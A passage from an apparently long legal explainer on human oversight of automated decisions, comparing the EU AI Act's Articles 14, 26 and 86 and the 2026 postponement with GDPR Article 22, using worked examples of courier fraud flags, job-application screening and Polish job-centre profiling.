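Companies will still have some reason to pretend that a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, because a company that claims this doesn't have to provide any of the four safeguards. Its customers then get no real human review before the decision and have no right to one afterwards. Colorado avoids this because its right to reconsideration can apply even if a person signed the decision, so a company gains nothing by arguing that the signature was meaningful. Germany's new rule for consumer loans does much the same. The UK could copy this without bringing back the ban, but it would need a new Act, because the minister can't amend Article 22C by regulation.

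## What does the AI Act require of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, whereas Article 22 and the British articles that replaced it apply to a decision about one person, such as Anna's loan or a courier's account. The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the software's provider and its deployer. In June 2026 the EU's legislators postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for software that assesses job applicants, workers or borrowers.

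Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make software high-risk. They include recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, and many tasks of the police, border authorities and courts. A second high-risk group covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, where the danger is usually physical. The same article on oversight applies to both groups.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

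If the delivery platform with 600 fraud flags a day bought its software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the platform is the deployer. The software is high-risk because it evaluates how workers behave. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, applies to the vendor first.

Under paragraph 1, the vendor must design the software, including a suitable interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. If the platform's staff see only a list of flagged names, they can't tell which flags look wrong, and the design probably fails this requirement.

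Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight matters most where risks remain even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph also covers foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the vendor intends its flags to prompt a review, it can foresee that hurried staff will approve them all, so it can't design the software only for attentive reviewers.

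Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The vendor may build them into the software, for example by showing the reason for each flag. It may also, or instead, identify measures for the platform to carry out, such as a second opinion on long-serving couriers.

Paragraph 4 lists what the software must enable the platform's overseers to do:

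| Ability | What it could mean for the couriers |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions | The overseer knows that about one flag in 20 is wrong, and that road closures cause some of the errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to trust a flag too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "87" means an 87% chance of fraud or only a high rank on the list |
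| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can keep an account open, or reopen it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt all closures if the software suddenly flags 6,000 couriers instead of 600 |

The vendor has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system needs less than a complicated one. The duty on automation bias also requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of the tendency, and a person who is aware of it can still click "close" 597 times out of 600.

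### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose data protection law allows a stadium to compare 50,000 visitors with a list of banned fans. If the software wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000, it produces 50 false matches. A guard who wrongly confirms one false match in ten would turn away five innocent visitors. If a second guard makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, the two will jointly confirm one false match every two events on average. The word "separately" is important because the number may stay close to five if the second guard sees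 the first one's answer, or if both study the same blurred picture.

Recital 73 makes the two-person rule less strict. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the software to log their confirmations automatically. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the match, so an investigator at least knows whom to question.

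The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those authorities have the most obvious uses for the technology, so the exemption could cover a large share of matches in practice. But a police force can't exempt itself, because the exemption has to come from the law.

Officers covered by the exemption still can't leave the decision to the software. When the police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) forbids basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output, and Article 5 has the same rule for live identification. Neither ban has an exception for consent or for decisions that another law authorises, so both are stricter than the police directive's ban.

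### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the platform must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The data protection regulators' tests for meaningful involvement don't mention support. The Act doesn't define "support", but it could well include time, so a reviewer with 84 seconds per case could argue that she doesn't have the support she needs.

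The platform must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the software and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must tell couriers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work. A bank that follows the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty, but it must still appoint competent overseers.

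Anna's bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make the decision on her loan. Articles 14 and 26 do not give her a right to speak to the overseer or ask that person to look at her case. A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### No duty to decide each case

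Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and that the system enables them to override it. Except for biometric identification, it doesn't require a person to make, approve or even see each decision. Other parts of the Act imply that software will sometimes decide alone. The definition of an AI system includes "decisions" among its possible outputs, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform people about systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions".

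The platform could therefore let the software close all 600 accounts at once. One trained employee would watch the daily totals, examine a sample, reopen accounts closed by mistake when she found them, and switch the software off if something went badly wrong. With the right tools and enough support, that arrangement could satisfy Articles 14 and 26, even though nobody would have looked at most of the cases. The Platform Work Directive forbids it, and whether Article 22 of the GDPR also does is a separate question.

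The overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", but the same provision lets her "reverse" an output, so on its wording she may act afterwards if accounts close within a second. The requirement that measures match the risk is a better argument for individual review. If software refused asylum applications, a sample check might never be effective oversight, because an applicant could be deported before anyone noticed the mistake. A court could reach that result through the word "effectively", but none has had occasion to because the duty doesn't apply yet.

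### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Some software in the Annex III areas is exempt from the oversight rules because its role is so limited. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets one of four conditions. The examples below follow recital 53, with two adapted to a recruitment office.

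| Condition | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Detecting duplicates among thousands of job applications |
| Improving the result of a human activity already completed | Polishing the language of a rejection letter that a recruiter has drafted |
| Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Showing that a teacher has marked one pupil more harshly than her usual pattern |
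| A task that prepares an assessment | Translating an applicant's documents |

These conditions come close to a narrow definition of the decision support that legislators considered harmless. Even a program that only influences a recruiter is normally high-risk. By comparison, the CJEU counted SCHUFA's score as a decision only if lenders "draw strongly" on it.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that a person's involvement makes no difference. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, explains that this involvement doesn't change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft as saying that providers can't claim the exemption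 merely because a person oversees the system. A careful reviewer can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 while the software remains subject to the AI Act.

Under the draft, providers also couldn't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. If one program extracts skills from a CV, another scores them and a third drafts the rejection, the Commission would assess the three together. It would do the same for AI agents that coordinate their actions. The draft would also treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, which Hogan Lovells calls a very significant expansion. The draft could still change, and the guidelines will not bind the CJEU.

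A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before selling the system, it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the documentation, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance, so a provider that wrongly considers its system exempt may sell it for years without any oversight measures.

### Judges and crime prediction

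Recital 61, on courts, is the closest the Act comes to a general statement about replacing human judgement. Under it, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are not binding, however, and the articles treat as high-risk, but do not ban, software that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A court could use such software under Article 14 with a judge as overseer. A rule that the judge must personally weigh the evidence has to come from national law, as in Italy.

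Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing an offence based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 postponement didn't affect it.

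Here "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in Article 22 it refers to whether a person took part. Suppose police software gives Omar a high risk score because of his age, his debts and his street, and an officer studies the score for an hour before she puts him under surveillance. Her review doesn't make the score lawful. The exception covers only systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, such as a witness having seen Omar unload smuggled goods.

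Recital 42 makes this a little less clear, because it describes the forbidden predictions as made without reasonable suspicion and "without human assessment thereof". A police force might argue that any human assessment makes its system lawful. But the article is clearer, and it prevails over the recital.

### The amendments of 2026

The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It explains in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date risked significantly increasing costs. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and came into force on 27 July.

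| Systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on a further extension. The advice is sensible, although the legislators have already postponed a fixed date once.

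Articles 14 and 26 did not change. The general duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI is now weaker, since companies must "support" AI literacy but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26(2)'s competence and training requirements for overseers remain.

The rule for older software may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this to each type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 may keep selling the same design in 2029. Neither the vendor nor its customers would have to meet Articles 14 and 26 for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no deadline.

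This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, but few can do so for long. A fraud model that nobody updates gets worse as fraudsters adapt, and customers will ask for new functions. Much depends on whether retraining a model on fresh data is a significant change in its design, which the regulation doesn't settle.

### Standards and guidelines still in draft

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The vendor could then be much more certain that it complies than it can be from the word "effectively" alone.

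The draft standard for oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN. It has no legal effect yet. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that by early December the Official Journal had published the reference of only one harmonised standard, which covers quality management. DIN's catalogue also lists a draft international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but as guidance it wouldn't create the presumption of conformity by itself.

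Few couriers are likely to have commented on the draft, which DIN sells for at least €105.20. On 27 November the European Ombudsman announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters for oversight because deciding whether a reviewer needs 84 seconds or 15 minutes is partly a choice about how many wrongly closed accounts to tolerate, and couriers have as much interest in that choice as engineers.

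The oversight standard is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will help the vendor more than the platform. Deployers will depend on the Commission's guidelines. The amending regulation added Article 26 to the topics these guidelines must cover, but set no date for that part. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) still described guidance on requirements and obligations as yet to come. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile published its own guide to Article 14.

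### What counts as "effective"

Critics complain that "effectively", the central word of Article 14, has no agreed meaning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when she understands the system's limits well enough, and that compliance tests are likely to be complex too. An inspector can easily check that the platform has a stop button and a training certificate, but neither shows whether the employee would notice a wrong flag.

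Planting cases with known errors would measure how often overseers catch mistakes, but someone would have to set the pass mark. If overseers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, a regulator might accept the result for temporary suspensions and reject it for permanent closures. For software that helps diagnose cancer, catching even 19 might not be enough.

The best defence of Article 14's vague wording is that different systems need different pass marks. The article has to work for a lift, a credit score and a border camera, and any number written into the Act would have been wrong for most of them. Legislators can reasonably set the aim and leave the measurement to standards that experts can revise. Cornelia Kutterer of the Université Grenoble Alpes, quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR. Courts applying Article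 22 of the GDPR have made an equally vague idea more concrete, as when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked Uber for examples of cases in which its team had made a difference.

That defence works only if the standards are published and measure whether overseers find errors, not only whether the organisation has a procedure. It also assumes that people can find those errors. The same IAPP article reports the objection that humans don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. If experiments show that overseers rarely catch errors in some kind of system, better wording won't help, and the provider would have to make the software more accurate or not sell it for that use.

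### Who answers for poor oversight

The other main criticism is that Article 14 lets providers leave the difficult part of oversight to their customers. Suppose a vendor sells recruitment software with the instruction that a trained recruiter should check every rejected application. An employer receives 20,000 applications, and the software rejects 19,000 of them. Two recruiters working 35 hours a week would need more than 22 weeks to check them at five minutes each, so the employer fills the jobs without checking them.

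The vendor can then cite the instructions it gave, and the employer can blame the software it bought. A practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act writes for the IAPP that deployers often see their own duties as "the vendor's job". Applicants whom the software wrongly rejected may find that neither company thinks it was responsible for catching the error.

Both companies have a legal problem. The employer has ignored the instructions and hasn't given its overseers enough support. The oversight measures that the vendor identifies for the employer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and a check that would take a typical customer five months hardly meets that standard. If the vendor could feasibly have built in something better, such as a screen that groups rejections by reason so that a recruiter can spot a faulty rule in an hour, it will struggle to show that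 its design allowed effective oversight.

It also makes sense to give deployers part of the task, because the vendor doesn't know how many recruiters the employer has, can't train them, and can't protect them from a manager who dislikes delays. Only the employer can do these things, so a law that put the whole burden on vendors wouldn't require anyone to do them.

The Act does less to ensure that the two halves fit together. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system, including how they will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Anna's bank would have to do this assessment, and might discover before using the system that it had too few staff. A private employer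 or a delivery platform normally wouldn't have to, so it could find out about a shortage only through monitoring or a complaint, after the software had already rejected applicants or closed accounts.

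## Can a decision comply with the AI Act and still break Article 22?

Yes, an employer can supervise its recruitment software exactly as the AI Act requires and still break Article 22 of the GDPR each time the software rejects an applicant on its own. A recruiter who decides every case herself can also comply with Article 22 while using software that breaches the AI Act.

### The AI Act leaves the GDPR alone

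Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the wording that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or the police directive, with two reservations that do not change Article 22. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias, and Article 59 covers supervised test environments for new systems. Article 2(7) addresses a concern from 2022, when Thouvenin and colleagues thought that a general ban on automated decisions could hardly be reconciled with an AI Act that permits most systems under certain conditions.

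Under Recital 10 of the AI Act, people keep their data protection rights, "including the rights related to solely automated individual decision-making". Data protection authorities also keep their powers, so they can fine an employer for automated rejections that break Article 22 even if another authority has inspected the software under the AI Act and found nothing wrong. Recital 63 adds that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws, such as data protection law.

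### A gate or a switch

Article 22 concerns a decision about one applicant, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern the software.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A high-risk AI system, even if it only supports decisions |
| Who must comply | The controller, such as the employer | The provider, for the design; the deployer, such as the employer, for staffing and use |
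| When a person matters | Before each decision takes effect or, under an exception, when the affected person asks | While the system is in use |
| What she must be able to do | Change this decision after considering the relevant data | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| The affected person's rights | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge where an exception applies; an explanation | To know that the system is in use; an explanation under Article 86; no right to a new decision |
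| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher; for smaller companies, whichever is lower |
| Applies | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III |

A vendor of hiring software can therefore breach Article 14 of the AI Act before anyone has applied for a job. An employer can breach Article 22 of the GDPR using only a spreadsheet formula. The GDPR also lets people sue for damages, as consumers have done against SCHUFA. The AI Act lets people complain to the authority that supervises compliance, but it doesn't itself create a right to compensation.

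Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the two roles to a gate and a switch. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without her, as when a system acts only once she approves. She is a switch if the process runs by itself and she can step in to stop or change it, as when a system acts unless she objects within ten minutes. Based on the wording of the two laws, they find that Article 22 seems to require a gate and Article 14 a well-prepared switch.

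### An employer that oversees its software well

Suppose a logistics company advertises 20 accounting jobs and receives 2,000 applications. Its software rejects 1,600 on the night they arrive and passes the other 400 to a recruiter, who reads each one and decides. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR, explains that software that screens or filters job applications is high-risk under the AI Act.

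Karin knows the software's weaknesses and can stop it at any time. She rereads 100 random rejections and finds four that were wrong, all for applicants with foreign degrees. That suggests about 64 mistakes among the 1,600 rejections, although with such a small sample the real number could be half or double that. She stops the software, has the vendor correct the fault and runs the rejected applications again, which brings 50 people back into consideration.

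The company and its vendor have a good case that they complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Karin had the training and authority she needed, noticed a malfunction, stopped the system and reversed some of its results. The Act didn't require her to read the other 1,500 files.

Ines, who has a Portuguese degree, was one of the 1,600. The software rejected her on Monday night, before anyone had opened her application. It reinstated her application a week later, but the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* that a breach of Article 22 doesn't depend on anyone objecting, so the company broke the law on Monday unless an exception applied. The same is true of the roughly 1,500 applicants whom the software was right to reject, because Article 22 has no exception for accurate software.

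None of the three existing exceptions fits well. At five minutes each, one recruiter could read the 1,600 applications in 133 hours, or less than four weeks, so the company will struggle to show that it needed software to decide. The Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22 would make that easier to show. Applicants who want the job can hardly refuse consent freely, and few laws authorise a private employer to reject people automatically. Even under a valid exception, the company would have to offer all 1,600 applicants the chance to have a person reconsider their cases, which Karin's sample doesn't do.

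The company could not satisfy both laws just by holding the rejection letters until Friday and letting Karin withdraw any of them. Baum and Laux distinguish this from reviewing past results, because she can change a rejection before it takes effect. But if she doesn't open an application, the letter goes out exactly as it would have without her. That would pass the test for the British intelligence services, which requires only that somebody had an opportunity to influence the decision. Article 22 requires real influence, so somebody has to consider each of the 1,600 before the letter goes out.

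### An employer that decides every case itself

Suppose another company also receives 2,000 applications, and its recruiter reads them all. The software scores each applicant, but she often disagrees with the scores. She interviews 30 people ranked in the bottom half and rejects several ranked near the top. Nobody has trained her to use the software. The vendor developed the score from the careers of sales staff, so it is a poor guide to accountants, but the instructions don't mention this.

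Article 22 doesn't apply to these rejections, because the recruiter had real influence on each of them. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, though, the vendor will breach them by failing to explain the system's limits, and the employer will breach them by assigning oversight to someone without the necessary training. An authority could fine both companies even if every applicant had received careful attention.

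The AI Act may seem to punish a company that harmed nobody, because it covers the risk that the software creates for all its users. A careful recruiter reduces that risk only while she does the job. The next one may be busier, or may assume that a score of 85 means something.

The example also depends on how independent the recruiter is. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether a person could have formed the same judgement by other means. This recruiter could, because she read the applications themselves. If she had read only summaries that a language model wrote, and the model had left out Ines's degree, she couldn't have corrected the omission however carefully she read. The decision would formally be hers, but she wouldn't have considered all the relevant data, as she should under the EU guidelines on Article 22. The British draft guidance is stricter about training. Under it, a reviewer should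 understand the system's limitations, so even the recruiter who reads every application might not count as meaningfully involved.

### What applicants lose when a recruiter steps in

If the logistics company hires a second recruiter who reads and really considers the 1,600 applications before any letters go out, Article 22 no longer applies to any of the 2,000 decisions. This is the result the article is meant to produce, and applicants like Ines probably have a better chance of getting through.

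But when the ban in Article 22 does not apply, neither do its safeguards. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects by mistake has no right to have a second person review her case, to give her point of view or to contest the rejection. She would have had all three rights if software alone had rejected her under a valid exception. She also has no right to an explanation under the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's narrow reading of Article 15 of the GDPR.

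The AI Act still applies, because the software is classified as high-risk no matter who decides, but none of the Act's oversight duties entitles a rejected applicant to a second decision. Germany avoided this gap for consumer loans. Its new rule, which implements the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, lets a borrower demand that a person step in even if an employee made the decision. Job applicants have no such right under the GDPR or the AI Act.

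### The explanation right in Article 86

The AI Act gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

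The main difference between Article 86 and the GDPR is that Article 86 doesn't require the software to have decided alone. If the recruiter rejected Ines after looking at a score of 38, she can ask what part the score played and what else counted against her. The fourth Uber driver in Amsterdam lost his claim to an explanation because employees had interviewed him before closing his account. Under Article 86 that interview wouldn't matter if the fraud software counted as high-risk and had contributed to the decision.

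Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It doesn't cover a fixed rule in a spreadsheet, or software that actually qualifies for the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. It is less specific about the person's data, whereas the CJEU requires a GDPR explanation to show which data the organisation used and how. Applicants must ask for an explanation under Article 86, while the GDPR requires organisations to provide some information about automated decisions without being asked. Article 26 of the AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system.

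Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. If software alone rejected Ines, she would therefore rely on Article 15 of the GDPR. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right will probably remain secondary to the older one and is limited to high-risk systems. That is fair for solely automated decisions, but when a person had real influence on the decision, Article 86 may be the only explanation right an applicant has.

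How often Article 86 is the only source of a right to an explanation depends on whether the GDPR's explanation right extends to decisions in which a person took part. The CJEU hasn't settled this. If the GDPR right does extend to them, Article 86 adds less. Defenders of the narrow reading can argue that the EU's legislators would hardly have created Article 86 if the GDPR already covered such decisions, but a 2024 law is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2016.

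Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer takes, which may also leave a gap for credit scores. If a credit agency runs the scoring software and sells only the score, the agency may be the deployer while the bank takes the decision, so the borrower might have no claim against either. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating a decisive score as a decision in itself, and it could do the same here.

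The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social ministry, includes a chapter on how companies can respond to requests under Article 86. The Act's list of duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million includes Article 26 but not Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law.

### Can oversight count as involvement?

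Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer therefore stands outside the individual decisions. If the process can't run without her approval, she is part of what needs overseeing, and they doubt that she can keep a critical distance from it. Merely clicking "approve" on every case doesn't make someone an overseer, even if the process can't run without that click.

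They conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require. The logistics company example partly supports this. Karin brought 50 applicants back by finding one fault, whereas a recruiter who approved 1,600 rejections without reading them would have brought back none.

But the comparison works only because the recruiter is careless. Baum and Laux read Article 22 literally and find that a perfunctory human check can satisfy it. Regulators reject that reading, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it when Uber couldn't show that its risk team's work was more than symbolic. A recruiter who approves everything unread satisfies neither law. The fair comparison is between Karin and a recruiter who reads the files. That recruiter would probably help more of the wrongly rejected applicants, but at a much higher cost.

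Lazcoz and de Hert prefer to read the two sets of rules together. They want human intervention to be part of the oversight of the whole system, so that an organisation can't shift its responsibility to the software. At the logistics company, this would mean telling the recruiters what Karin discovered about foreign degrees, so that they would know which rejections to distrust.

The two positions conflict less than they seem. Baum and Laux are right that overseeing a system and deciding a case are different tasks, so Karin's competence can't turn the decisions on the 1,500 files she never opened into human ones. Otherwise, an employer could escape Article 22 by appointing one good overseer, and the AI Act would reduce the GDPR's protection, contrary to the Act's Article 2(7). Lazcoz and de Hert's approach is more useful for judging the person who does decide. A court deciding whether a recruiter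 was competent enough under Article 22 could reasonably ask whether she had the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act, such as understanding the system's limits and staying alert to automation bias. This is supported by Recital 10, under which the AI Act's rules should help people exercise their data protection rights.

In a small company, one person may have to do both jobs. Baum and Laux accept this but treat it as a design problem, since she would be checking her own process. They suggest that someone else review the overall pattern, and that the software show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A company with a single recruiter might ask its finance director to reread 20 rejections a month.

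### Records for two different questions

The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but will often find it difficult to prove from them that its recruiter was really involved.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log can't establish even whether a person was *able* to intervene. The log shows that the software rejected Ines at 23:14, but not whether anybody on duty had the authority to stop the rejection or how much time they had. Making the log longer or tamper-proof doesn't help unless it records both. Janssen bases this argument on the structure of the records. He has planned an experiment in which groups of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but his report contains no results.

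Even a log that met his standard would mainly help show compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 22, the employer also has to show that the recruiter used her power to influence the decision about Ines, so it needs a record of what she considered. The logs may also have been deleted by the time anyone asks for them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 on accounts that Uber had closed between 2018 and 2020, so logs kept for only six months would have been no use to either side.

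### Waiting for joint guidance

The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities cooperate, are writing guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EU's own data protection supervisor, the EDPS, expected them in early 2026. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS said only that they would come later in the year. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the guidelines would not wait for changes to the AI Act, but those changes came into force in July and no draft seems to have appeared by early December. The EDPB did finish similar guidelines in September on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's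 law on online platforms.

The guidelines may not resolve the question of the 1,600 rejections even once they are published. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* described an EDPB official's outline, which covered transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. The outline did not mention human oversight or Article 22, although the part on accountability could cover them. The guidelines may allow a company to combine its data protection impact assessment with the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers. That would reduce paperwork, and a company that described its procedure once for both laws might notice that its overseer never sees most of the rejections.

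### What applies until December 2027

Employers and lenders don't yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. For most decisions about jobs, Article 22 is therefore the only EU rule in force that requires a person's involvement. The Dutch fine on Uber is based on the GDPR. Platform workers also have a right to a human decision in the few member states that have implemented the Platform Work Directive. The Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a credit check uses automated processing, and the national rules implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

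Some of the AI Act already applies, including its prohibitions and the softened duty on AI literacy. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* calls 2 August a genuine deadline despite the postponements. Since then, for example, the provider of a chatbot that interviews applicants has had to make sure they know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

Article 86 seems to have applied since the same day. The amendments postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The *Article 86* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

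Ines would probably have trouble using Article 86 this year. The rule that classifies recruitment software as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, though she could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The harder obstacle is Article 111(2), which exempts older systems whose design doesn't change significantly. Read literally, it also frees an employer using today's software from Article 86. A court might look for a narrower reading, because it would be odd for legislators to bring a right into force in 2026 that hardly anyone could use, but the wording favours the employer.

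Article 2(11) of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A government could therefore require a human decision on every dismissal now, without waiting for the high-risk rules.

The gap between the two laws could last well beyond 2027. If the logistics company buys its software before December 2027 and the vendor never changes the design significantly, the AI Act won't require the company to have a trained overseer like Karin. Article 22 has no exemption for older software, so the company would still need someone to consider the 1,600 applications.

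## Do human reviewers correct automated decisions in practice?

Human reviewers often fail to correct automated decisions. Clerks in Polish job centres changed almost none of their software's results, and doctors at an American insurer reportedly signed refusals in batches. In experiments, professionals followed much of the wrong advice they received. Reviewers did better when they had time and could find information the software had not used. The law helps Ines only if the recruiter who reads her application also notices that the software misjudged her Portuguese degree.

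### Four minutes in a Polish job centre

In 2014 Poland began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Job centres offered almost nothing to the third or so in the lowest profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the program took eight facts, such as age and disability, from the job centre's records. A counsellor asked the person 16 more questions and ticked the answers, and the program used a points system to compute the profile. The counsellor could then change the profile.

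About half of the counsellors changed a profile at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. They had to type a justification for each change, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded it. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds per question. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

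The low rate of changes probably doesn't mean that the software was good. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose which answers to tick. The program's list of 22 reasons for not finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the program computed. The ministry had advised counsellors to keep the questionnaire hidden, so the person could not see or correct the answers. By Bygrave's test of real influence, a counsellor who chose answers this way took part in the decision, and the unemployed person may have been worse off as a result. The British draft guidance fits this case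 better, because it doesn't count entering data as involvement.

Poland's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, even after four years of case-by-case review. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to get the lowest profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set out in an act which data the program could use. The government then planned to abolish the system by December 2019.

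### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

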